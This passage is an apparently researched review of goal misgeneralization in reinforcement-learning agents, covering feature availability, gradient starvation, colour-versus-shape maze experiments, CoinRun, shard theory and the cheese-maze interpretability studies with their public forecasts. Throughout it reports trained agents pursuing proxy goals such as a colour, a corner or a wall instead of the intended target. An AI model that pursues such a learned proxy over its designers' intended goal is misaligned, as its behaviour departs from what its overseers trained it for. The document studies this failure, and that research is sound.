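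They built artificial classification tasks with two features and varied these properties separately. They made a feature more available by amplifying it, either by repeating it in the input or by giving it a larger range of values. They made a feature less available by passing it through layers of random nonlinear transformations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had in effect amplified the dish in their game by marking it on extra grids.

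When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was right less often than the other feature. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLUs was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the direction of the bias for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, using some simplifying approximations. Such a network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

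*a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂

where *a* is a feature's amplification and *μ* rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has a *μ* of about 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has a *μ* of about 1.04. The less reliable feature should therefore win once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the other. If the two are equally predictive, the more amplified one always wins. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias, not its size.

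Making an object larger in a picture amplifies it as a feature. Hermann and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the label. When the circle was larger, the classifier relied on its colour more than an ideal classifier would, even if the square's colour predicted the label better.

If an agent has only ever found reward at a yellow line, "yellow" and "line" both predict reward perfectly, so the agent should favour whichever is more available. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts Hermann and colleagues' terms but says that availability is "much harder to uniquely define mathematically" than predictivity. It lists several competing definitions, including how slowly a feature varies across the input, how short a program can compute it, and how well a simple linear classifier can read it from an untrained network.

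Some measures of availability are no use for predicting in advance which feature a network will favour. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability during training, and finds that it rises when the feature is more strongly correlated with the label. The measure therefore mixes availability with predictiveness, which Hermann and colleagues wanted to separate. When the data contained two shortcuts, it also failed to detect the one that the network learned later. Measuring how easily features can be read from an untrained network avoids mixing the two properties, and there is some evidence that it works. Hermann and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Hermann and Lampinen that when two features are equally predictive, networks typically favour the one that was easier to read before training.

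### How one feature crowds out another

Ease of extraction explains why a network learns one feature first, but not why it fails to learn the other later. One possible reason is gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined for cases in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues gave a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

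Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a network for giving the right answer a low probability. In a two-way choice, the size of the correction from each example is 1/(1 + e^*m*), where *m* is how strongly the network favours the right answer. At the start, *m* is about zero, so the correction is about 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised *m* to 5, the correction is about 0.007, roughly 75 times smaller. The network would have to learn any harder feature in the same example from that smaller correction.

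Pezeshki and colleagues prove that when two features occur together in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof covers wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights. In a simple demonstration, they trained a network to separate two curved groups of points. The network used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the groups. When they shifted the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network relied on one coordinate and ignored the other, even after longer training.

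Their experiment with coloured digits resembles the choice between colour and shape, but it is a less clean test than it looks, because colour was the better guide to the training labels as well as, presumably, the easier one. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, and the researchers coloured the digits so that colour matched the training label 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Deliberate errors in the labels meant that shape could match only 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the colours for the test, accuracy fell to 23.7 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey digits.

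A penalty on very confident outputs raised accuracy to 68.4 per cent. The network still learned the colours but also learned the shapes, which is good evidence that learning the colours had kept it from learning the shapes.

PPO does not train on labelled examples, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. A similar effect seems likely in the actor, because updates shrink once the agent reliably chooses the right action and the reward matches the critic's estimate. If so, once an agent can find the line by its colour, further training would teach it little about the line's shape.

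### What someone could have predicted for the yellow line

Hill, Clark and colleagues ran a very similar test in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), four years before the first maze results. Their agent moved around a simulated room, received a one-word instruction, and earned reward for bumping into whichever of two objects the word referred to. A made-up word, such as "dax", always referred to a black pencil. The researchers then asked for a "dax" and offered a blue pencil and a black fork.

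An agent that had also learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose the object of the same colour. Hill and colleagues suggest this may be because the input gives the agent direct access to colour, whereas it has to work out shape. But an agent trained on 20 shape words and no colour words favoured shape.

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had found the opposite preference. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, grouped new objects by shape rather than colour, though the strength of the preference varied greatly between random seeds. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet's categories, many more of which depend on shape. The maze agent started from random weights and had not been trained on ImageNet, so Hill and colleagues' agent was the better precedent.

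Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested the preference more systematically. They trained classifiers on simple pictures in which an object's colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the same label, then mixed the features to see which one the classifiers had used. Three very different kinds of network followed colour almost perfectly, and the results varied little across ten sets of initial weights.

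Scimeca and colleagues also measured how hard each feature was to learn on its own, by finding the smallest network that could memorize the labels. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. This ranking closely matched the order of preference. They explain it with Valle Pérez and colleagues' bound on the probability of simple functions, so here the availability and simplicity accounts are nearly the same. The advantage of their version is that researchers can measure each feature separately before running the test.

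Other evidence counts against a general preference for colour. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) trained classifiers on pairs of features drawn from three shapes, three textures and four colours. The classifiers favoured whichever feature covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the ranking, and once the researchers controlled for size, they found no preference for colour, shape or texture. The classifiers were less likely to favour features that varied more between examples or looked more like features of other classes.

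Wolff and Wolff also changed a network's apparent preference for texture without retraining it. They gave a photograph classifier pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Among the pictures where its answer matched either the shape or the texture, it classified only 21 per cent by shape. That share rose to 88 per cent when they removed the texture from the background and halved the object's size.

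Most of this evidence favoured colour, so a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that the maze agent would go to the yellow gem. Pixel count alone would not have favoured either colour or shape, because the two occupy the same pixels in a line.

### The gem, the star and the line

In the first version of the maze experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It always went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. In the final version, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow line, and it chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 cases. Both results seem to confirm the prediction.

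Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem when they repeated the final version. The game draws its picture at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line disappear completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20 per cent of the time.

This bias is not enough to explain the result. An agent with no preference between the objects, which went to whichever one it could see and otherwise reached either by chance, would choose the gem about 65 per cent of the time, well below the observed 89 per cent. An agent that always went to a visible gem, and reached either object by chance when the gem was hidden, would choose the gem about 90 per cent of the time. The observed figure is therefore about what a consistent preference for the gem would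 produce, ignoring accidental encounters on the way.

But the shrinking also undermines the comparison between colour and shape. When the objects were visible at all, they were often only one to four pixels across, which leaves hardly any shape to detect. Someone who had measured how available each feature was in the shrunken picture would have predicted the outcome with confidence, but mainly because the agent could barely have learned to use shape.

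### A thousand agents in a simpler maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a cleaner version of the experiment, with a 5-by-5 maze in which the agent could see the shapes. They redrew the objects in pure colours and removed dead ends so that neither object could block the way to the other. These changes also cut the training time from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They trained more than 1,000 agents, using the original network design and algorithm, and tested them on over 10 million episodes.

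An agent sometimes steps on one object on its way to another. The researchers measured how often this happened with an invisible object and found a rate of about 20 per cent, so an agent that always heads for the gem should reach it first about 80 per cent of the time. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with about 96 for an agent moving randomly.

At first, the new maze reproduced the original result. The first agent they trained on a yellow line reached the gem before the red line 81 per cent of the time. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference.

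When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents in both groups remained competent. An accompanying forum post, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning*, contrasts agent 3016, which went to the green line, with agent 3472, which went to the yellow gem, although the two differed only in their seeds. With a blue line, every agent preferred the gem, and some became less competent.

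If the agents had simply preferred colour to shape, a green line should have done no better than a red one, since neither is yellow. The difference arises because the input represents colour in red, green and blue channels, with no separate channel for yellow. A yellow pixel has high red and green values and a blue value of zero, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel, or both.

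The maze also differs in this way from the tests by Scimeca and colleagues, whose classifiers had to tell colours apart to name the right class. The maze agent never saw a second object in training, so it only had to distinguish the line from its surroundings and did not need to learn "yellow" as a person would understand it.

### What the agents detected

The two tests should come out differently depending on what an agent has learned to look for.

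| What the agent looks for | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| High values in red | No preference | Gem |
| High values in green | Gem | No preference |
| High values in both | Gem | Gem |
| A line shape, in any channel | Line | Line |
| A line shape, in green only | Gem | Line |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents that relied on the green channel preferred the green line, while those that relied on the red channel preferred the gem. They conclude that the misgeneralization happened mainly through colour. Their explanation for the red-channel agents fits the table, but their explanation for the green-channel agents is incomplete. The gem and the green line have the same value in the green channel, so an agent that looked only for high values there should have had no preference.

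The last row offers one explanation. An agent may have learned the shape of the line, but only as it appears in the green channel. A red line would not appear in that channel, so the agent would see only the gem. It would then seem to follow colour in one test and shape in the other, though its goal had not changed. Or some agents may have responded to green and been slightly put off by red, and so would be more attracted to a pure green line than to a yellow gem. Giving agents a choice between a green line and a green gem would distinguish these explanations.

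Ramanauskas and Şimşek found further evidence for the role of the channels when they replaced the game's background textures with plain black and trained 100 new agents. These agents divided roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they used both channels. Agents that favoured the green line over the red one also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line. The first preference accounts for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (*R*² = 0.56).

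That relationship is substantial, but it leaves 44 per cent unexplained, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected it to be stronger. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent had learned both colour and shape, and gave more weight to shape.

In a further experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, so that only one colour channel contained the line. They expected no misgeneralization because the agents had no choice of channel. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half of the agents went for the gem. The researchers write that they don't know how to explain this. In other tests, agents trained on the red line seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated those lines as walls. The green in the yellow line might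 have put some agents off in the same way, but this is a guess.

This was the closest thing to an advance prediction in the study, and it failed. Knowing which channels contained the line was not enough to predict which object an agent would choose.

### Could availability have predicted the split between seeds?

On a black background, the yellow line has the same values in red and green. The random initial weights don't favour either channel, so an agent should be about equally likely to learn to rely on red or green. Any difference would have to come from other things in the picture, such as the walls or the mouse. This symmetry is enough to predict the roughly even split between the red and green lines without a further theory of learning, but it doesn't determine whether each agent will rely on one channel or use both.

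Gradient starvation suggests that agents should tend to rely on one feature. If a network's initial weights happen to make red slightly easier to read, the network should learn to use red first, which would leave a smaller training signal for learning to use green. Many agents had no strong preference, so this effect was incomplete at best. The theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues concerns features of unequal strength, so it gives no firm prediction when the strengths are nearly equal.

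The game's nine textured backgrounds should have broken the tie, because their brightness is unevenly distributed between the colour channels. A bright line stands out more in a channel where the background is dark. Most agents trained with these textures chose the gem over the red line, which suggests that they relied on green. Availability would have predicted this if the line contrasted more strongly with the textures in the green channel than in the red, and anyone could have measured that contrast from the training pictures. Ramanauskas and Şimşek analysed the textures only after seeing the agents' behaviour. When they used black or grey backgrounds, the difference between the red and green lines disappeared, which supports their explanation.

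Predicting what a particular seed will do requires a measurement on that seed's network. One could fit a linear classifier on each untrained network to locate the line from the red channel alone, and another to locate it from the green channel alone. If Hermann and Lampinen's finding carries over to these agents, the trained agent should rely on the channel that was easier to read before training. With 100 seeds and 40 minutes per agent, the test would take little compute, and it could clearly show the prediction to be wrong. The seed also changes the training levels, so even a good measurement of the initial weights might predict only part of the variation.

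Rare behaviour would be much harder to predict. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and compared them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. The researchers searched many measurements for unusual agents, so some of the oddities they found are probably due to chance, though a strong preference over 1,000 test levels is not.

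If one agent in 512 behaves in a certain way, someone who trains ten agents has about a 98 per cent chance of never seeing that behaviour. The colour of the test object can also hide much more common differences. Most of the first 100 agents behaved alike when tested with a red line, and only tests with a green line showed that they had learned different things. The consistency between seeds in the original experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a shared goal than it seemed.

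Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be too simple for an agent to learn anything general about colour or shape. They expect more complex agents to develop a real preference between the two.

### The conspicuous coin

The agent in CoinRun did not learn to pursue the bright yellow coin, the object that people find most conspicuous. Anyone who used "salient" in its everyday sense would have predicted the agent's goal incorrectly.

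Availability is a better predictor for the critic, whose estimates followed the end wall. The wall covers many more pixels than the coin, and in the experiments with circles and squares, size was enough to make a classifier rely on the larger object. But other parts of a level look somewhat like the end wall, and Wolff and Wolff found that networks are less likely to rely on a feature that resembles others. They propose subtracting this kind of noise from pixel count but don't say how to weight the two, so a forecaster who had measured both still wouldn't have known which would matter more.

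The actor is a harder case. Size, amplification and nonlinear transformation are properties of the input, so they can't be used to compare a direction of movement with a coin. The coin also wasn't too hard to detect, since the published CoinRun network had a feature that responded to it.

One could extend the account by treating a fixed tendency to press certain buttons as the most available feature, because the network doesn't have to extract it from the input. Gradient starvation would then explain why the actor never learned to depend on the coin. Moving right already worked, so little gradient was left for learning anything else. The extended account also fits the line maze, where the goal was placed at random, so no fixed direction would have reached it reliably. But nobody included such tendencies in the definition of availability before the CoinRun result, and the experiments that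 support the account compared only features of the input.

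## Reinforcement history and the cheese maze

Another account of the learned goal is that training strengthens whatever the agent was doing when it earned reward, and the agent then does the same in similar situations. An unfamiliar level may resemble several training situations at once, so the agent can have several competing tendencies rather than a single learned goal.

### Shard theory

The best-known account of this kind is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, mainly to explain human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Pope and Turner call the resulting influence on later decisions a "shard". In another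 of their examples, which *shard theory is it true for humans* recounts, a baby who likes juice learns to grab the pouch, to move around looking for it, and to work out where it might be. Each habit helps the baby get juice in a different situation.

According to the LessWrong forum's entry on *shard theory*, training strengthens a neural network's circuit (a group of units that together perform some computation) when the circuit contributes to behaviour that earns reward. The circuit is then more likely to become active again when the network receives similar inputs. The entry suggests that shards in large networks might be sophisticated enough to model as negotiating with one another, but explaining the behaviour of a mouse in a maze doesn't require such a model.

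Suppose the mouse earns reward for reaching cheese that is always near the top right corner. In a large maze, most of the route is the same wherever the cheese is in that area, so training strengthens a tendency to head up and right from far away. The last few steps depend on exactly where the cheese is, so training also strengthens a tendency to go to nearby cheese. If someone then moves the cheese to the bottom left, the two tendencies can conflict.

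*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) describes a research programme that aims to explain how an agent's learned values depend on its schedule of reinforcement. In principle, this could yield advance predictions, because anyone can work out from the training levels what a successful agent will be doing when the reward arrives. But it is hard to decide which new situations count as similar to the training ones. A test maze can resemble the training mazes in how far the mouse is from the corner, how far it is from the cheese, or what the surrounding walls look like. A record of rewarded moves doesn't determine which of these the network will respond to, so the theory also requires some account of availability or simplicity.

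### Moving the cheese away from the corner

The mazes that Langosco and colleagues used range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, with one route between any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. Smaller mazes are centered in the picture and surrounded by wall, so the maze's top right corner can be anywhere between the middle of the picture and the picture's top right corner. The mouse therefore can't find the maze's corner by learning one fixed position.

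Reinforcement history alone doesn't explain why the mouse in the first experiment, trained with the cheese always in the corner, ignored the cheese when it was placed elsewhere. Every successful route had led to both the cheese and the corner, so a shard theorist might have expected the mouse to keep seeking both. Gradient starvation could explain why it sought only the corner, but that argument is part of the availability account.

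Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot within a square region at the top right, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers. Turner later found a few videos in which an agent trained with a 15×15 region failed to go to the cheese, although a region of that size covers many mazes entirely.

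This is surprising if the agent learned only to go to the corner square, because in a large maze it would then usually miss the cheese, even in training. It is less surprising if the agent learned to go to the corner region and then look for cheese. That policy earns nearly full reward in training and fails only when the cheese is outside the region.

### Hubinger's green arrow

The cheese maze was based on an experiment that Hubinger proposed in 2019. An agent would learn to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow marked the exit. Researchers would then test it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. Hubinger listed three possible outcomes: the agent might be unable to navigate the larger maze, go to the end as intended, or navigate competently to the arrow.

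In this proposal the visual marker is the wrong goal and the place is the right one. Langosco and colleagues reversed these roles by making the cheese the intended goal, but their mouse went to the place instead. If it had learned the same way with a green arrow, it would have passed Hubinger's test. Even a human reader of the proposal reported being unsure, on seeing the larger maze, whether the agent was meant to go to the arrow or the exit.

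Hubinger offered the arrow as an illustration and wanted experiments to show which proxies agents prefer, so the result doesn't refute a firm forecast. Still, anyone who applied his criterion, that proxies should be simple to specify in terms of the input, could reasonably have chosen the arrow and been wrong. An arrow is a distinctive patch of colour, whereas a network has to find the end of a maze from the arrangement of its walls.

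Rohin Shah, who later suggested the term "goal misgeneralization", replied with a forecast for an agent whose network had a memory. If researchers moved only the arrow, Shah thought the agent would more likely than not still navigate competently, to either the exit or the arrow. If they also made the maze larger, Shah thought it would more likely than not fail completely, though this depended on how they presented the maze to the network.

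The competent mouse of 2022 supports the first forecast, although its network had no memory. It doesn't test the second, because the training mazes already included every size. Neither forecast specifies which goal the agent would learn. Shah saw little value in finding that out, since there were so many possible goals that training would almost inevitably lead to a wrong one.

Shah also disagreed with Hubinger about what the failure requires. Hubinger thought an agent needed to search internally over possible actions before it could have an objective that failed to carry over. Shah argued that learned rules of thumb could be enough. In the published cases, researchers produced the failure with standard convolutional networks, without building in any search, but these cases don't settle what happens inside the networks.

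### The forecasts of 2023

In early 2023, a small team led by Turner studied one of the networks from the 2022 experiments, which had been trained with the cheese in a 5×5 region. Before the team published its results, Turner, under the username TurnTrout, posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which gave the facts about training and invited readers to predict the results publicly. The replies are the best record of predictions made in advance about any of these agents.

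The main question was what the mouse would do when the cheese was outside the 5×5 region. Respondents also described which features of a maze would matter and how the network might work. They then gave probabilities that the network had a single goal that it planned towards, several goals that depended on context, or something stranger. Other questions were whether the team could edit the network to ignore cheese, and how often the actor would choose the move that the critic rated highest. An appendix contained questions about whether each of ten distances, such as that from the cheese to the corner, would affect the mouse's choice when the others were held constant.

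Most of the detailed replies described much the same behaviour, in which the agent generally heads towards the top right but is also drawn to nearby cheese. They differed much more about what to call it. Five respondents gave probabilities for at least two of the three options.

| What the respondent expected the mouse to do | One goal | Several goals | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the top right, but turn to cheese within about five squares | 10% | 40% | 50% |
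| Go to cheese within some threshold distance, and otherwise to the corner | 0.5% | No figure | 99% |
| Head for the top right, but wander if the cheese is in another far corner | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Go up and right at first, and take cheese only if it is fairly close to the corner | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Get stuck between the corner region and the cheese | 80% | 15% | 5% |

The last of these respondents, whose reply is undated, expected one goal but also described an "awkward nash equilibrium" between two destinations, so respondents may not have used the categories in the same way. The respondent who refused to give a figure for several goals wrote that it depended on the definition. The behavioural forecasts are therefore much easier to score than the probabilities.

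Another respondent predicted that the mouse would take the shortest route to the cheese in very small mazes, wherever the cheese was, but would go to the top right first in very large ones. The respondent was 75 per cent confident that if the cheese was in the top left or bottom right of a very large maze, the mouse would reach it less than 33 per cent of the time within the number of steps it usually took to reach cheese in the top right. The team's main results don't include a success rate for those corners.

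The respondents could have known some of the results before making these forecasts. The questionnaire linked to the 2022 paper, which showed that agents kept using location when the region grew. The first respondent in the table had also talked to the team about its findings and warned that this might have influenced the answers. So the replies are better evidence about the details, such as which distances matter, than about the agents' tendency to go to the corner.

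The same respondent called "go to the right in general" and "when near the cheese navigate to it" the simplest algorithm. They added that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, so it may be easier to learn to approach cheese anywhere than only in the top right. The respondent who expected a threshold relied more on the agent's history, reasoning that the mouse had rarely needed to move down or left and so would be worse at reaching cheese in those directions. Simplicity, network design and reinforcement history all led to similar forecasts, so a correct forecast doesn't favour one of them over the others.

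### Where the mouse went

When the team placed the cheese anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner. The researchers focused on mazes with a "decision square", a fork where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1 per cent of these mazes. The questionnaire didn't include a question about the overall rate, so no forecast can be scored against this figure.

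The choice depended heavily on where the cheese was. In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour to collect cheese on its way to the corner, but in another it ignored cheese that was only two squares from the start.

To find out what mattered, the team used logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. If *p* is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, the model has the form

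log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + *b*₄*x*₄

Each *x* is a distance, and its *b* measures how the odds of reaching the cheese change as that distance grows and the others stay the same. For example, a coefficient of −0.623 means that a one-unit increase in the distance multiplies the odds by about 0.54. The team fitted the model to 8,000 random mazes and checked it on another 2,000.

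| Distance | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| From the fork to the cheese, in steps along the path | −1.084 |
| From the fork to the cheese, in a straight line | −0.623 |
| From the cheese to the top right square, in a straight line | −2.786 |
| From the fork to the 5×5 corner region, in a straight line | +1.326 |

The model predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3 per cent of the new mazes. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese would have been right in 69.1 per cent, so using the four distances eliminated nearly half of the errors. But the team fitted the coefficients to this agent's behaviour, and chose the four distances from a longer list because they improved the fit, so the model did not predict the learned goal in advance.

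Turner argued that the results are evidence against a common view of training, in which training selects the policies that earn the most reward and inductive bias only breaks ties. He claimed that if this view were right, the agent should have learned always to go to the cheese, because the corner was no longer a perfect proxy for it. One respondent questioned whether anyone holds this view, since it implies that a network that simply memorized its training data would usually be selected.

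Turner also overlooks the policy of going to the corner region first and then looking for cheese. This policy earned nearly full reward in training, so selection by reward doesn't rule it out. Turner is right that "go to the corner" alone doesn't describe what the agent learned. But the in-between behaviour is compatible with selection by reward, as long as we count conditional policies among the candidates.

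### How the team's own predictions did

The team got the idea for most of the distances in the regression from watching videos of the mouse in test mazes, so its expectations about them weren't advance predictions. The exception is the straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing whether this distance mattered after controlling for path length.

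The reasoning came from shard theory. In training, the mouse earned reward for moving towards nearby cheese, and cheese can be close in the picture even when the path to it is long. An agent that maximized discounted reward would respond only to the number of steps to the cheese. The first analysis seemed to confirm the prediction, and the team made it one of the main results.

The two distances from the fork to the cheese are hard to separate, because cheese that is far away in a straight line is usually also far away on foot. Peli, the team member who did the statistics, examined this in a follow-up with 10,000 new runs, of which 5,239 had a decision square. The correlation between the two distances was 0.886. The variance of each coefficient is then larger than it would be without the overlap by a factor of about

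1/(1 − 0.886²) ≈ 4.65

Statisticians often treat a factor above 4 as a warning sign.

With three distances in the model (all but the one from the fork to the corner region), accuracy was 82.4 per cent. Leaving out either of the distances to the cheese lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the other supplied most of the same information. Leaving out both lowered it to 77.3 per cent. In a further batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance did not lower accuracy. Peli therefore downgraded the support for the claim about straight-line distance to weak evidence, and Turner regretted having made it a headline result. The first respondent in the forecasting exercise had gone further than Turner, predicting that straight-line distance would matter and path length would not.

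The evidence for path length is much better. When the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became less likely to turn towards the cheese. The questionnaire had raised the worry that a longer path gives the mouse more chances to go wrong, even if the cheese attracts it just as strongly, because it picks its moves at random according to the network's probabilities. The team avoided this problem in the edited mazes by looking only at the first move from the fork.

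The distance from the cheese to the corner also had a consistent influence, and it was the strongest in both analyses. In the forecasting exercise, one respondent had given a 90 per cent probability that the straight-line version of this distance would matter. The result fits the idea that the tendency to seek cheese is most active in places like those where it earned reward, but it also fits a mouse that heads for the corner and makes small detours on the way.

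The team wrongly expected the mouse to be more likely to go for the cheese when the fork was close to the corner region, as it usually was in training. The coefficient for the distance between them had the opposite sign. In the follow-up, this distance on its own predicted no better than always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese, and it helped only in combination with certain other distances. Peli concluded that the effect was a statistical artifact. The respondent who had given 90 per cent to the previous factor gave this one only 40 per cent.

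The researchers had also expected to find two goals, the cheese and the top right, but in several mazes the mouse settled in neither place. In one, it stopped on the right-hand side, far below the 5×5 region. The team at first dismissed such cases as exceptions, and later concluded that there were more than two shards. This may be correct, but if researchers can add a shard whenever the agent does something unexpected, it's hard to see what behaviour would count against the theory.

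Before the results came out, a reader of the TurnTrout questionnaire had raised a similar concern, asking whether the team had also written down what it would expect if its assumptions were false. Otherwise, the reader pointed out, the team could easily explain away a failed prediction and keep its assumptions.

### Subtracting the cheese

The team also looked for separate tendencies inside the network. It recorded the activity halfway through the network with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without. The team called the difference between the two recordings, a list of 32,768 numbers, a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the network's activity at every step made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese and head for the top right. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the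 vector did very little, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in about the same place. This suggests that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at that location from the network, rather than weakening a general tendency to seek cheese.

In a related experiment, the researchers found 11 channels (grids of activity within the network) that visibly tracked the cheese. They could often draw the mouse to a chosen part of the maze, most reliably towards the top right, by setting a single value in one of these channels artificially high. The network therefore has parts that respond to the cheese and affect where the mouse goes, and the mouse can still navigate to the corner without them. These findings support describing the mouse's behaviour as the result of several influences. They are weaker evidence that those influences arose the way shard theory proposes, because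 the team examined the network only after training.

### A discounting mouse or a stronger one

Peli considered whether a single utility function could explain the same behaviour. The simplest version gives the cheese and the corner fixed values and discounts each by the number of steps needed to reach it. This explains why path length matters, but not why straight-line distance does. In training, however, 40 extra steps reduced the value of a reward by only about 4 per cent. For path length to matter much, the mouse would have to discount more steeply than that or value the two destinations almost equally.

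A more elaborate version does better. Suppose the mouse receives some value on every step, and more when it is closer to the corner, plus a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese. Suppose also that it discounts the future and doesn't know the episode ends at the cheese. Such a mouse would avoid cheese that took it far from the corner. Peli doubted that this version would fit the detailed results but thought it deserved a fair test. The strongest remaining evidence against the simple version is the effect of the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, since the evidence for the other straight-line effect is weak.

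A commenter on Peli's analysis raised a different objection, that perhaps the network was just too weak and a better agent would find the cheese. They proposed training DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, on the same mazes. They offered an even bet that it would reach the cheese more than 90 per cent of the time in test mazes, and gave it about a 20 per cent chance of exceeding 99 per cent. They also offered a small bounty to anyone who ran the experiment.

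Turner said a result above 90 per cent would be somewhat surprising and one above 99 per cent very surprising, and offered to work out odds after reading more about the algorithm. Turner also defended the original network, which had reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, as had a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. The discussion ended without an agreed bet, and neither reported running the experiment. The 2026 corner experiment doesn't settle the question, because the mice that learned to go straight to the cheese had often seen it outside the corner in training.

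In the same exchange, the commenter made a prediction that would be easy to test. The commenter proposed training an agent with the cheese in either the top right or the bottom right, and predicted that it would find cheese elsewhere in well over 69 per cent of test mazes. Nobody had yet trained such an agent. Asked where it would go when it missed the cheese, Turner leaned towards a path that led far to the right and ended either high or low, but wasn't sure whether the agent would learn one tendency to go right or a separate tendency for each corner.

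Other researchers later tested the original network in a maze with no walls. They expected cheese to affect the mouse only within a limited area, and it did change the mouse's preferred moves strongly nearby and hardly at all further away. This fits the threshold that some respondents had expected better than it fits Peli's finding that the effect of distance was fairly smooth. Without cheese, the mouse headed for the top right only when it was near an edge or a corner, and showed no clear direction in the middle. But an empty maze is very unlike anything in training, so the mouse may have lost some of its skill there as well as its tendency to head for the top right.

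The researchers also predicted, wrongly, that the later layers of the network would carry no information about cheese outside this area. Simple classifiers could use the activity in almost every layer to detect whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse was, and were still 90 per cent accurate at the actor's output. The network carried information about distant cheese even when that cheese had almost no effect on where the mouse went.

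## Frequent intermediate rewards and the key-collecting agent

Shard theory starts from what an agent was doing when it earned reward, while another account focuses on the useful steps that came earlier. An agent that takes such a step more often than it earns the reward may come to pursue the step for its own sake, even when the step is no longer useful. Langosco and colleagues call such a proxy "denser" than the intended goal. Their analogy is human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

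The main evidence is Keys and Chests, a game in which opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. Unusually, about two years before the first results, someone had identified in writing the wrong goal that agents would learn.

### Rewarding something other than success

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separated the reward that an agent learns from and the "fitness" by which a designer, or evolution, judges it. For a given agent, they looked for the reward function *r* that maximizes

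E[*F*(*h*)]

where *h* is everything that happens in the agent's lifetime if it learns from *r*, and *F*(*h*) is the resulting fitness. One candidate simply pays the agent for fitness, so the best candidate can't do worse than that. It can do much better if the agent has little time or a poor view of its surroundings.

In one experiment, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps in a 3-by-3 grid of corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only when standing on it. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. A bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about 1 worm on average, because it kept expecting food where it had already found some. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. A bird with the best reward function, which mostly rewarded actions it hadn't recently tried in the same place, ate about 409.

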